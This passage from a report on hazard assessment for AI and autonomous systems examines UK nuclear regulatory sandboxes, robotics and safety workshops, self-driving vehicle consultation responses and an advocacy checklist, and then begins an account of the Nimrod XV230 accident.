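- the system meets them when it enters service;
- the system will still meet them in the future.

Adelard added a linking claim that a system meeting the requirements is acceptably safe. A missing hazard would do the most damage to this claim, because a system could meet every requirement and still be dangerous if none of them covered that hazard.

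At the sprint workshop, the participants first challenged the description of each task. Adelard then presented the mock case, and the group put its ideas on a shared map with four columns. The table gives examples for the robot, which by then was to work inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material.

| Column on the map | Examples |
|---|---|
| Key evidence | The arms' greatest force compared with what the glovebox can withstand; how people respond to alarms; how the arms can fail |
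| Challenges | How to analyse the AI's failure modes; unforeseen consequences of learning; how to dispose of the system |
| Benefits | Lower radiation doses; possible round-the-clock work; less waste |
| Other comments | How much confidence a numerical claim needs; whether the operator or the AI decides; whether the robot could cause a nuclear chain reaction |

The group then chose four topics for each use. The two regulators do not describe a vote or a scoring method for this step, so it is unclear how much influence each side had.

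### Making the inspection task narrower

The panel's original idea for structures was very broad, covering digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to a real component, and estimates of how long parts would last. The organisers moved these subjects to a separate workshop because they were so difficult. Some participants still thought the task too broad, so the group narrowed it to helping inspectors find defects before a part fails. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, currently find about 90% of defects.

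The hazard depends on whether the AI is an adviser that recommends parts for inspection or a supervisor whose advice can cancel an inspection. If an adviser overlooks a cracked pipe, inspectors may still find the crack on their normal rounds, but if a supervisor overlooks it and the inspection is cancelled, nobody looks at the pipe. Cancelling needless inspections also has a safety benefit because it reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation.

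The four topics were how to introduce the AI in phases, how people and AI interpret different kinds of data, how to keep the safety case valid when the AI changes, and what skills the designers and operators need. The participants suggested starting the AI in an advisory role on equipment with no safety significance. They also thought someone should represent the AI's output when a panel of engineers makes a decision. Because the AI would probably not recognise a broken camera or light, they wanted protection that did not use AI.

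Industry representatives chose the topics for the separate workshop in advance. At the workshop, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) said it would be difficult to use machine learning as the primary argument for the components that matter most to safety. Narrowing the task made the sandbox more manageable but also moved one of the hardest regulatory questions out of the main exercise.

### Making the glovebox task harder

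The group instead made the robot task more specific and harder, because it found "optimise robotic movements" too vague and too simple to teach the participants much. In the new version, robot arms would process highly radioactive material that technicians now handle themselves. The arms might hold tools, and the AI could work in either of two modes. In the supervisory mode, a person would steer the arms remotely while the AI pushed back through the controls to prevent collisions. In the autonomous mode, the AI would carry out the whole task while a person supervised remotely.

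The two main hazards in the new description were danger to the operator and a leak that contaminates the surroundings and creates a large amount of radioactive waste. The four topics were whether a safety case could include a numerical reliability claim for the AI, how to design the rest of the system, how people and AI would work together, and how the system might change over its life.

### From a leak to the evidence against it

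One way to cause a leak is to drive an arm through the glovebox wall. In simplified form, the chance of a leak by this route during a task is

P(leak) = P(AI drives the arm into the wall) × P(wall breaks, given the impact).

A project would normally try to estimate both terms, but the participants did not think anyone could currently justify a figure for the AI. They also worried that requiring one would encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard reliability grade for safety equipment, had failed.

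ONR and the Environment Agency therefore advise users to assume that the AI will fail in any case where its failure could have serious consequences. The first term in the formula then becomes 1, so the chance of a leak equals the chance that the wall breaks. The project now needs evidence about the wall, and engineers know how to produce that evidence.

The participants' key design change for autonomous operation was to replace the ordinary glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force the arms might exert in a fault. They also discussed using weaker arms and a layout in which the arms could not hit the containment.

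The tools make this evidence harder to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arm can push with a force of 400 newtons. That force produces a pressure of 200 kilopascals when spread over a flat gripper of 20 square centimetres, but 400 megapascals, 2,000 times as much, when concentrated on a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre. A test with an empty gripper would therefore be weak evidence about a robot holding a screwdriver. The project would need to know the greatest force the arms can exert after a control fault, every tool they might hold, and the strength of the weakest window or seal.

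Once the containment is strong enough, further study of the AI's collision errors would change few decisions about this kind of leak, so it would have little value under the value-of-assessment test. The containment would not prevent every leak, because a seal could wear out without a collision. The two regulators also acknowledge that some of these controls would be difficult to add to existing plants.

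### A separate hazard analysis for each mode

The danger to the operator depends on how the AI is used, and ONR and the Environment Agency call for a hazard analysis of each mode. In the supervisory mode, the AI might fail to push back before a collision, or it might push back when the path is clear and lead the operator to steer somewhere worse. In the autonomous mode, nobody is steering, so the supervisor may notice a problem too late. Someone might also have to go near the radioactive material to free a stuck arm.

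The participants wanted the system to enter a safe state automatically after a fault and give the operator enough time to decide what to do next. This requires a safe state to exist, and whether one does was among the doubts recorded on the sprint map. Stopping is usually safe for an empty arm but may not be for one tipping an open container.

They also recommended locking the AI's algorithms to prevent uncontrolled changes, and thought it unlikely that a system that kept learning in use could be justified as safe. Monitors could look for indirect signs of trouble, such as more dust or waste than expected. Because performance can depend on lighting and temperature, tests that a manufacturer would normally run at the factory might have to take place on site.

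These recommendations give a project a fairly clear list of evidence to collect, but they are less useful for deciding how much evidence is enough. The two regulators accept that testing alone may not support a reliability claim. They suggest judging whether the whole system meets its requirements, which again depends on having the right requirements.

### Why the topics were not a hazard shortlist

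The eight topics in 2023 were subjects for discussion, not individual hazards. "Human/AI coworking", for example, could cover the hazard of an operator taking control too late. A topic can cover many hazards and share some of them with other topics. A leak from the glovebox came up under reliability figures, system design and later changes to the AI.

The possible chain reaction on the sprint map, which nuclear engineers call a criticality accident, shows why the difference matters. A participant suggested that the robot might be strong enough to change the form of the radioactive material, or might bring in a moderator, a substance such as water that slows neutrons and can make a chain reaction easier to sustain. A containment that withstood every blow from the arms would not prevent such a chain reaction. Criticality did not become one of the four topics, and the regulators' account of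 the deep dives does not mention it again.

Leaving out criticality may have been reasonable, because the group was working on a mock case and had only a few workshops. A real project would still need to enter criticality in its hazard log and analyse it if the material could go critical. A team that used the four topics as its shortlist would omit criticality, even though someone had thought of it in the first workshop.

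The participants had also written the two main hazards into the revised task description before they chose the topics. Choosing the topics together so mostly affected what evidence the group discussed, and had little effect on which hazards the mock case addressed.

### The second sandbox: four dutyholders and two uses

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the second exercise, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026. The four dutyholders were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield Ltd, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. The Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator also took part.

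ONR had more influence over the choice of uses this time. It named both in its June 2025 funding bid, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), before formally inviting dutyholders to join. But it did not choose them alone. Sellafield and Rolls-Royce had expressed interest before the bid, and ONR's innovation lead said in Innovation News Network's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* that the proposal came from discussions with the industry and other regulators. After winning £260,000 for the project, ONR said it was open to other ideas within the project's remit, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*, but the two uses stayed the same.

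One use was weld inspection, and the other was nuclear waste characterisation, which covered two separate applications. The AI in all three applications would analyse images or video. Its developers would train it on labelled examples and then freeze it so it would not keep learning in use.

| Application | What the AI would do | Performance target | Other check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Find defects in radiographs and decide which need action | Detect 90% of defects needing action, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews those defects and samples the other radiographs |
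| Waste sludge | Estimate from video how runny the sludge is | Characterise at least two of every three drops correctly | Qualified staff decide how much to put in a storage skip |
| Waste sorting | Identify particular items | Keep the present record of no items sent to the wrong waste stream | A gamma detector checks the items the AI identifies |

Each use went through a two-hour technical workshop, a half-day sprint and a one-day in-person deep dive. The dutyholders supplied more detail than in 2023, which allowed discussion of specific workflows and targets.

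### What the targets would show

The main hazard in weld inspection is a leak of radioactive material through an undetected defect. The target for the AI is the current industry standard. The simplest way to show that it meets this target could be to test it on 29 independent, representative defects and require it to find them all. An AI with a true detection rate of 90% would pass less than 5% of the time (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). A test that allowed one miss would need 46 defects.

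Even these small numbers may be hard to reach for rare types of defect, because good manufacturing produces few examples. ONR says the team should consider at the start whether it can use data from elsewhere or synthetic images. The AI first finds defects and then decides which need action. If each stage worked 95% of the time and their errors were independent, together they would only just reach 90%.

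An AI that matches the human detection rate is not necessarily as safe. A human inspector who misses one defect in ten may miss different kinds on different days, while an AI could miss the same kind every time, such as lack of fusion between the metal parts, and leave it in welds across the whole plant. The radiographer might find the pattern by sampling cleared radiographs, but only if the samples are large enough to include some of those defects.

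ONR also notes that the developers trained and tested the models without any normal images. A system that flagged every radiograph would do very well on a test that contained only defects. The developers would need normal radiographs to find out how often the AI flags a sound weld and creates unnecessary work.

ONR gives no confidence level for the sludge. If the AI got 80% of individual drops right and its errors were independent, it would get at least two out of three right about 90% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because drops of the same sludge filmed in the same light may all lead to the same error. The developers had also not yet created the training data.

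In the sorting application, the AI detected about 80% of the items it should have, while the manual process had no errors. How dangerous the misses are depends on what the AI is meant to remove. If it removes intermediate-level waste from less radioactive low-level waste, the items it misses stay in the low-level waste, and a gamma detector that checks only the items the AI identifies would not catch them. If it removes low-level items from intermediate-level waste, the missed items go into more expensive storage than they need, which is much less dangerous. A hazard analysis would have to determine how dangerous the misses are before anyone could decide whether 80% was good enough.

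These targets don't necessarily contradict the 2023 conclusion that nobody could make a numerical claim for an AI component, because a detection rate on test images is easier to measure than the chance of an accident, particularly for a fixed model with one task. But if a safety case used the 90% figure to justify fewer human inspections, it would rely on a numerical claim about the AI, and the earlier doubts would apply again.

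### What is likely to attract regulatory attention

ONR writes that the participants clarified "what is, and is not, likely to attract regulatory attention" by discussing AI roles with greater effects on safety and the environment. This finding would help a project most with its shortlist, but ONR does not publish a list of roles that would or would not attract attention.

The report groups its technical findings under six headings: skills, suppliers, assurance of machine learning, the safety case, the relationship between people and AI, and the setting where the AI works. ONR adds that the AI did not play a significant role in some of the proposed workflows, and that other steps partly reduced the consequences of its failures. An AI that can remove a human check would therefore probably attract more attention than one that adds a check. In the weld example, an obvious place to start the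 assessment would be the decision to clear a radiograph without a person looking at it.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which ONR commissioned and published in April, gives a more explicit way to grade applications. It considers how much autonomy the AI has, how its failures would affect safety, and whether people or monitors could detect those failures. If the effect on safety is minor, Adelard rates the risk as low when failures are detectable and medium when they are not. If the effect is significant, the ratings rise to medium and high.

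A missed weld defect is hard to detect because the radiograph goes into the "cleared" pile, so it would rate higher than an equally serious error that set off an alarm. Adelard leaves failure frequency out of the grading because it may be too hard to determine for AI. The grading can therefore be used early in a project, but an AI that fails every day can get the same grade as one that fails once in ten years.

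### Why the hazard list may stay incomplete

A companion report from the consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), argues that the opacity of a trained model undermines any claim that a team has identified all its potential hazards. Hazard analysis usually requires engineers to know how each part responds to its inputs and how it can fail, and they often don't know either of these things about a trained model.

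Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including the people and organisations around it, before looking closely at the AI. The team sets the system's boundary, models the system from several points of view, and then questions each part using guidewords, such as "more", "less" and "other" for a flow of data. In the weld system, "less" might lead someone to ask what happens if part of a radiograph is missing. The team also decides when to repeat the analysis, since a change to the training data can introduce new errors.

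A safety case can deal with an AI failure by showing that the rest of the system tolerates the failure, that something else prevents harm, or that the AI reduces other risks by more than it adds. The strong containment around the robot arms is an example of the first if the arms can hit it harmlessly. The gamma detector is an example of the second, at least for items the AI wrongly picks out. The safety case for an AI that kept inspectors away from radiation might rely partly on the third.

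Adelard expects full autonomy only in uses with no safety significance, or in settings where external constraints limit what the system can do, such as a robot in an enclosed space. In 2023 the participants reached a similar conclusion about the glovebox, but Adelard wrote the mock case for that exercise, so its later research is not independent confirmation. Adelard also calls for more research on hazard analysis for AI, including a theoretical exercise on a whole system, which neither sandbox had produced.

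### Did the exercises support principles over fixed rules?

In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency described the topics for the two uses as "very different". They took this as a sign that regulation should be based on principles, because fixed rules might not suit every application. The reasoning is plausible, but the topics overlapped more than this description suggests. Both sets covered how to keep a safety case valid when the AI or its surroundings change, and how people use the AI's output.

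In the second sandbox, both uses had the same four topics:

- the requirements for the AI component;
- whether it meets those requirements;
- monitoring and revalidation after it enters service;
- teamwork between people and AI, including trust and support for decisions.

The first three topics closely match the three claims in the mock safety case, so the template may have determined them. The applications were also more alike than in 2023, since they all used fixed models to analyse images. They included sorting waste and reading radiographs, whereas the 2023 applications included steering a robot arm and planning pipe inspections.

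The identical topics weaken the argument from 2023, because if different topics are evidence for principles, identical topics should be evidence for common rules. Yet ONR concluded that the second project had confirmed the advantages of goal-setting regulation. The expert panel had already endorsed that approach in May 2023, before the deep dives, according to ONR's *Expert panel sessions explore use of AI in nuclear sector*. Support for goal-setting regulation came before the topics were known and continued whether they differed or matched, so it does not depend much on the topics.

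The performance targets are better evidence, because a regulator does need to let each project justify its own figure for them. A rule that every AI must detect 90% of what it is meant to find might suit weld inspection, where it matches current practice. But it would be meaningless for estimating how runny sludge is, and too weak for a sorting process that now makes no errors.

Other findings could fairly easily become fixed rules for the glovebox, the welds and the waste. A regulator could require projects to lock the AI before use, assess the effect of every later change, and assume that the AI will fail wherever failure would have serious consequences. The two exercises therefore support common rules for the process and separate targets for each use, which is a weaker conclusion than a general preference for principles.

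### How other regulators' sandboxes compare

Before the 2023 exercise, ONR and the Environment Agency asked the CAA about its three years of running sandboxes, which followed a process of building, testing and learning. The CAA warned that many applications fail, but said the process still reveals problems and benefits quickly. The two regulators' account does not cover who chose the risks in the CAA's exercises.

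The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency opened its AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI medical devices, in 2024. Companies propose what to examine by applying with a device and a regulatory problem it raises, and the agency selects among the applicants. In the nuclear sandboxes, by contrast, the participants chose the detailed topics together after the uses had been selected.

Letting companies propose the problem makes good use of what they know about their own products, but their applications may leave out problems they have not noticed or would prefer not to discuss. A joint workshop gives the regulator and outside experts a chance to raise such a problem, as someone did with criticality in the glovebox, although they may still not pursue it.

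The CAA's high failure rate is also a useful comparison for the second nuclear sandbox, in which ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. That finding is encouraging for the dutyholders, but a proposal can get through a discussion more easily than a test. ONR says that whether the applications can meet safety requirements will depend on their detailed design.

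### Can the regulator still judge independently?

A sandbox carries the same risk to a regulator's independence as other early involvement. Staff who took part may feel committed to the approach they discussed, and the company may treat their suggestions as promises. Even unbiased staff may return to the four topics they know and pay less attention to everything else.

ONR was aware of this concern from the start. In *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023), ONR's head of innovation said that the pilot had not compromised the regulator's independence. ONR gave a more substantial reply with the second sandbox, saying that an independent regulatory team would make any later decisions and that the findings were not a formal regulatory position. It repeated both points when it published the results.

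This separation helps because the later team will not have to defend its own earlier advice. But the team will still belong to the same organisation and may have learned about AI from the sandbox. ONR plans to share the lessons with its inspectors, and at least one nuclear safety inspector took part in 2023. This is a sensible way to build expertise in a small field, but later assessments could omit whatever the workshops left out.

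In its funding bid, ONR reported that dutyholders avoid new technology partly because they are unsure how the regulator will respond. It wanted to explore whether it could reduce this uncertainty without undermining its independent assessment. However, the more closely the later assessment team followed the sandbox, the less independent its assessment would be, even though dutyholders would gain more certainty.

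A reasonable compromise is for teams to use the sandbox to help predict what the regulator will ask, but not what it will accept. The weld inspection team could expect ONR to ask how it would detect a kind of defect that the AI always misses. It should not expect ONR to accept a particular sampling rate because nobody objected to it in a workshop. The later team could also read the full hazard log before the sandbox report, so that the four topics did not limit what it looked for.

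How sandboxes are funded could make the problem worse. The government funded both, although an industry group paid for Adelard's work in 2023. The second sandbox had the stated aim of accelerating the use of AI. ONR is now considering whether the industry could pay for future exercises according to priorities agreed across the sector. That might make sandboxes available when projects need them, but dutyholders would then fund the exercises as well as help choose the subjects. Uses with large savings, such as the estimated £100 million to £500 million for sludge alone, would have an advantage over dangerous uses that save little.

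### Who judged the results

The organisers of both sandboxes judged their own work a success. For the first, ONR and the Environment Agency based this judgement on positive feedback, reviews at the end of each session and progress against the project plan. ONR also planned to survey stakeholders to monitor the long-term effects. For the second, ONR reported that its partners thought the discussions had reduced uncertainty and increased the regulators' knowledge of AI. Those partners had only limited input into the report because the timetable was short.

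The feedback is reasonable evidence that participants found the meetings useful, but poor evidence that the meetings improved anyone's choice of hazards, because people can enjoy a discussion and still miss an important hazard. Neither exercise had a comparison group, and neither report gives the number of hazards that a dutyholder added to its log because of the sandbox.

The government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation also cited the sandbox as a successful example in November 2025, but the second exercise had begun only about two months earlier. ONR plans to review that exercise with its partners in early 2027. It could make that review more informative by comparing each dutyholder's hazard log from before the workshops with its current one and checking whether the discussions led to any changes.

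## What regulators and consultees say they want assessed

Regulators, safety specialists and members of the public have also said at workshops and in consultations which risks concern them. Their statements cover more sectors than the nuclear sandboxes did, but the people making them did not have to decide whether a particular system could operate.

### Inspection robots on land, under water and in the air

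On 2 September 2024, representatives of six regulatory and assurance bodies met at the University of Manchester to discuss robots that carry out inspections. The host was CRADLE, a research centre for robots that work in demanding environments. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) records the discussion, which covered three questions:

- What makes it hard to assure the safety of an autonomous inspection robot?
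- What evidence would show that such a robot is safe?
- How should a safety case for an autonomous system differ from an ordinary one?

After talks by the six bodies, smaller groups applied the questions to robots for railways, nuclear sites, underwater work and drone inspection. Participants wanted evidence including a hazard analysis early in development, proof that operators can intervene, and a safety system independent of the AI. The pond robot's mechanical guard would meet the last request, but the evidence can be hard to produce.

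Suppose an inspection robot moves at half a metre per second. Its operator takes four seconds to notice a fault and two to press the stop button, and the radio link adds another second. The robot travels 3.5 metres before it starts to brake, so the button cannot stop it from hitting a wall two metres away. To prove that the operator can intervene in time, a project would have to time operators who do not know when the fault will occur.

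The operator also needs a safe action to take. A robot that stops on a railway line is in the path of the next train, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. A robot that stops in a highly radioactive cell may need a person to retrieve it. The same request for operator control therefore leads to a different hazard analysis in each setting.

To show that the safety system is independent of the AI, a project could list every part the two share, such as a camera, battery or processor, then make each one fail in a test and check whether the safety system still works.

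The organisers made the answers anonymous and grouped them by theme. This may have helped people speak freely, but it means nobody can rank the answers or match them to a regulator. One person's passing remark can look the same as a demand that all six bodies would enforce. The rail representative came from the Rail Safety and Standards Board, which develops industry standards, not from the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates railway safety. The rail answers are therefore not a reliable forecast of what the regulator will require.

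### What safety specialists want from regulators

The International Workshops on Autonomous Systems Safety have brought together invited specialists from several industries since 2019. The 2023 workshop in Southampton focused on safety cases. *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Correa-Jullian, Grimstad and colleagues, 2023) lists 39 participants from 30 organisations. Most came from universities, research institutes and companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an American accident investigation body and a German government institute for workplace safety each sent a participant. The workshop's conclusions therefore mostly reflect what people outside regulatory bodies want from regulators.

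Participants thought that regulators might lack the expertise to check safety cases for autonomous systems. They also thought that some regulators had become more passive, which left developers unsure which safety goals would be enforced. They wanted developers to start the safety case early in the design. A speaker at the Hazards Forum's *Robotics and autonomous systems (RAS) safety* discussion described involving regulators while a system was still in development. The speaker found those regulators open to innovation, but this account does not show whether involving them early added any hazards to the list to be assessed.

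One proposal in Southampton was for regulators to set a minimum benchmark using standard data, scenarios and tests. The participants recognised that a system might pass the tests and still perform badly in use. Another proposal was to hold public hearings, as some American regulators do, so that a regulator without enough expertise could question outside specialists.

Correa-Jullian and colleagues also describe a "negative safety case", in which a third party argues that the system is unsafe. This could help with shortlisting hazards, because the third party would have a reason to look for ones the developer left out. Someone hired to show that a driverless taxi is dangerous might spend a day with a fire crew and realize that the taxi could drive over a fire hose.

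The participants found large differences between sectors. Railways have clearly defined safety criteria, but these may obstruct new technology whose risks are uncertain. Carmakers have standards for safety cases, but their safety criteria are less clear. The collision rules at sea rely partly on "good seamanship", which crews interpret for themselves. A rail project might therefore have to support a numerical claim about collisions, while a shipping project might need experienced mariners to judge whether the software's manoeuvres were sensible.

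*Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 workshop in Kraków, which had 30 participants. They were concerned about deliberate misuse, operators who rely too much on automation, and software updates sent to machines already in use. They wanted developers to learn from near misses and to test updates rigorously before release.

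They also discussed, but did not settle, who should decide what risk is acceptable. The possibilities they named were the public, experts, politicians and the people who deal directly with the system. This question affects the shortlist because a team cannot set a hazard aside as broadly acceptable until someone has decided what is acceptable, and to whom.

A survey at a maritime workshop run by the University of York in 2024 measured general confidence in how safety assurance for autonomous systems was developing. In *Navigating Towards Autonomy* (Centre for Assuring Autonomy, 2024), the organisers report that most attendees at first had no confidence, and that six months later the usual answer was "somewhat confident". The change is encouraging, but it could partly reflect who attended each event, and it doesn't show which hazards, if any, the industry now understands better.

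### Eighty responses on self-driving vehicles

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises 80 responses to Britain's 2025 call for evidence on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals. These responses give the views of consultees rather than regulators. The organisations included 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers, seven vehicle or technology developers and two from the emergency services and police. None registered as a disability group or an academic institution.

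The table gives the results for five of the proposals. The remaining respondents to each question were neutral or didn't know.

| Proposal | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the principles before deployment as the government described | 53 | 45% | 23% |
| Use them after deployment as the government described | 60 | 57% | 13% |
| Include a principle on equality and fairness | 59 | 85% | 10% |
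| Apply that principle to all road users | 55 | 80% | 2% |
| Leave certain subjects, including cyber resilience and explainability, out of the principles | 61 | 61% | 26% |

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion. The questions also influenced which subjects came up. Six of the 39 questions concerned fairness or people with protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability, so fairness would have come up often even if few respondents had considered it their main concern.

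Respondents who supported fairness often named specific hazards. They worried that sensors might miss children because of their height, or fail to recognise wheelchair users and people with guide dogs. Several pointed to face recognition systems that perform badly on non-white faces and feared that vehicles might have a similar weakness. Others named motorcyclists and horse riders. Many wanted every group of road users to become safer, and several asked for incident data on each group so that harm to one group would be visible even if the average was good.

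Evidence about small groups of road users takes a long time to collect. Suppose human drivers seriously injure one horse rider per 100 million miles (the numbers here are invented). A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without such an injury to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. If near misses were 100 times as common and reliably predicted injuries, three million miles without a near miss would provide similar evidence.

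Many respondents wanted companies to report near misses. Some industry respondents objected that near misses and other early warning signs were neither useful nor practical for judging a driving system. Another respondent pointed out that comparable data for human drivers does not usually exist. Some respondents wanted the government to define a near miss first.

The industry's objection is more convincing for public comparisons between companies, or between machines and people, than for finding hazards. An engineer who sees that a vehicle swerved late around a horse can add the event to the hazard log without knowing how often human drivers do the same. The European Commission's study of near-crashes also suggests that early warning signs are useful, although its data came from human drivers.

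Most respondents accepted that officials could assess cyber security through type approval and authorisation. Most of those who disagreed wanted a principle on cyber resilience, explainability or both. Some argued that type approval checks a vehicle at a fixed point, while attackers keep changing their methods. If the principles leave out cyber resilience, it becomes more important for another part of the process to require evidence of it throughout the vehicle's life.

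Respondents also disagreed about how safe the vehicles should be. Some thought the standard of a careful and competent human driver was too low, because people may tolerate fewer errors from machines and machines do not get tired. Others thought the standard was realistic, and warned that a higher one would raise costs and delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. One suggested alternative was to require vehicles to be safer than human drivers by a set factor, such as ten.

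A stricter target can lengthen the shortlist even if the vehicle stays the same. Suppose the limit on total risk is 100 units a year and one hazard contributes five, or 5% of the limit. If the government made the target ten times stricter, the limit would fall to ten units and the same hazard would use half of it, so a team could no longer treat that hazard as minor.

Several respondents wanted the government to rely on the United Nations safety case and add no requirements of its own, which would reduce duplication for manufacturers. But some critics thought the government already relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and compared the approach unfavourably with the regulation of medicines.

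### Hazards outside the machine

Some respondents cited government research that identified 66 roles performed by drivers, 21 of which would be difficult to fulfil without a driver or attendant on board. One respondent described an American case in which two men stopped a self-driving vehicle and harassed a woman travelling alone for several minutes. The vehicle may have behaved as its designers intended by stopping for people in its path, so a team that looked only for driving errors could miss this danger.

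Researchers at the University of York found a similar gap in the university's own safety programme. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 demonstrator projects, including seven in health and social care, four on road vehicles and three at sea. Only one project used a method to study the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings that a new machine joins.

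That project concerned an AI tool for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The team observed and interviewed people to learn how the work was done and how its parts affected one another, then used the results in its recommendations for the tool. A few other projects used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe interactions as well as component failures. Many teams consulted users or other interested parties, but asking people what they want from a robot may not reveal how it will change their work.

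In a project on robots that help fruit pickers, the team listed hazards and scored their severity. Preston and colleagues could not tell whether the team had considered the whole system, and concluded that it could have missed some hazards, though they do not name any. A possible example is a picker who takes a short cut across the robot's route because the farm pays by the basket. The designers might never learn about this unless they watched a normal shift.

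Remote supervision creates hazards of this kind too. Suppose one person on shore supervises six autonomous ships and needs 30 seconds to deal with an alarm. An analysis of a single ship would show a 30-second response, but if a storm set off alarms on all six at once, the supervisor would need three minutes to deal with them all. The hazard comes from the staffing plan, so further tests of the ship's software would not reveal it.

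The review by Preston and colleagues is better evidence about what technical teams choose to study than about how many hazards they miss. Its result of one project in 22 does not mean that the other 21 overlooked serious dangers. Some projects had narrower aims, such as clarifying the law on remote control centres, and did not set out to produce a full hazard list. Preston and colleagues also judged the projects afterwards, and they are developing a framework for the kind of study they found lacking.

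### An advocacy group's checklist

The Center for Auto Safety, an American advocacy group, wants regulators to examine many of these surrounding hazards before they approve a vehicle. The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) contains 34 yes-or-no questions, which the group intends as a supplement to a full safety evaluation. They include whether the company has shown that:

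- the vehicle will not injure anyone by what it does just after a collision;
- occupants and other road users are safe if the vehicle loses electrical power or its communications link;
- passengers can get out quickly in an emergency, whatever their physical or mental abilities;
- occupants have adequate protection from harassment and entrapment;
- nobody can use the vehicle to deliver dangerous goods without a customer on board.

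The Center for Auto Safety also asks whether the company has disclosed plausible, significant risks that it has not mitigated. This is probably the most useful question for checking a shortlist, because the company must reveal known hazards it has left untreated. Another question, about risks to emergency responders, might prompt the taxi company to think of the fire hose, but the company could answer it by describing only how the taxi gives way to ambulances.

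The format makes weak evidence easy to hide. A company can tick "yes" to confirm that it has "adequately" documented its operational design domain (ODD), though two assessors may disagree about what is adequate. The group does not rank its questions by importance or say how much testing would prove that occupants are safe after a loss of power. Its questions about mediation and insurance concern compensation after an injury rather than prevention.

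The group campaigns for firm, enforceable rules on carmakers, arguing that the public loses without them. Regulators have not endorsed its checklist, but several of its concerns, including harassment, vulnerable road users and incident data, also came up in the British responses, which included some from insurers and developers. The checklist's questions are worth using to search for missing hazards, even if a regulator would reject some of them as conditions for approval.

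### Agreement across sectors

The statements agree most on broad subjects. Specialists in several sectors want evidence about what people must do when the machine fails and how the system behaves outside its intended conditions. They also want checks to continue after deployment. The Manchester request for a safety system independent of the AI matches the nuclear sandbox participants' preference for protection that does not rely on AI.

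This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of events suggests, because the community is small. For example, the Rail Safety and Standards Board took part in both the Manchester and Southampton workshops. People outside the regulators also write on their behalf. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *How to achieve safe, trusted, and resilient autonomous systems* (2022) has a subtitle about answering "the regulators' questions", but its author worked for a technology company and held a fellowship with the programme. He wanted regulation to consider psychological harm, discrimination and environmental damage as well as physical injury. His article does not establish whether regulators share this view.

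The agreement also weakens when a project needs details. "Human oversight" could mean a nuclear operator with a stop button, a shore worker supervising six ships or a passenger who can call for help. Each arrangement needs different evidence. Sectors also differ on how much risk is acceptable and whether near misses are a fair measure of safety.

Nearly all the statements name hazards to assess, and very few identify one that a project can safely leave out. This is understandable, because workshop participants do not have to pay for analysing the risks they name, but may look careless if they dismiss one. Shortlisting hazards requires advice on what to leave out as well as what to include. A developer can reasonably use these statements to check for gaps, but they are a poor guide to how a regulator would divide a limited budget between collisions, cyber attacks and misuse.

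### From stated priorities to actual decisions

A regulator's decisions depend on its legal powers, staff and time as well as its stated concerns. An official might sincerely tell a workshop that cyber security is vital, then spend most of an assessment on brakes because her team has three brake engineers and no cyber specialist.

Regulators' records would better show which hazards they prioritise in practice. ONR's inspectors record why they choose each sample, and aviation authorities decide how closely to examine each part of a project. A researcher could compare those records with public statements and count how often the regulator requested more evidence, imposed a condition or refused permission because of each kind of hazard. If regulators regularly mentioned operator intervention at workshops but almost never asked applicants about it, developers would have reason to doubt that it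 was a high priority.

Even that comparison could mislead, because if developers took the workshop advice seriously, they would submit good evidence that operators could intervene, and the regulator would have little left to ask. The researcher would therefore need to read the applications as well as the regulator's questions, including the first versions submitted before anyone asked for changes.

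## Accidents and suspended permits: hazards that were left out or underrated

Accident investigators can obtain records that outsiders rarely see, such as hazard logs, internal emails and simulator results. These records sometimes show how a team came to leave out or underrate the hazard that later killed someone.

Accidents are a skewed sample of teams' decisions about hazards. Suppose 50 projects each exclude 100 hazards, and three of those 5,000 decisions lead to accidents. Investigators will study the three closely and have no reason to look at the other 4,997. We can therefore learn from accidents which exclusions mattered, but not how many were sound. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a hazard look more obvious than it was to the people who ranked it.

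### The Nimrod: a fatal hazard left open

The loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 is a good test of the safety case method because the aircraft had a safety case, and its hazard log included the hazard that probably destroyed it. The loss is no guide to autonomy, since the Nimrod was a crewed reconnaissance aircraft.

On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had carried out the first two phases of the safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

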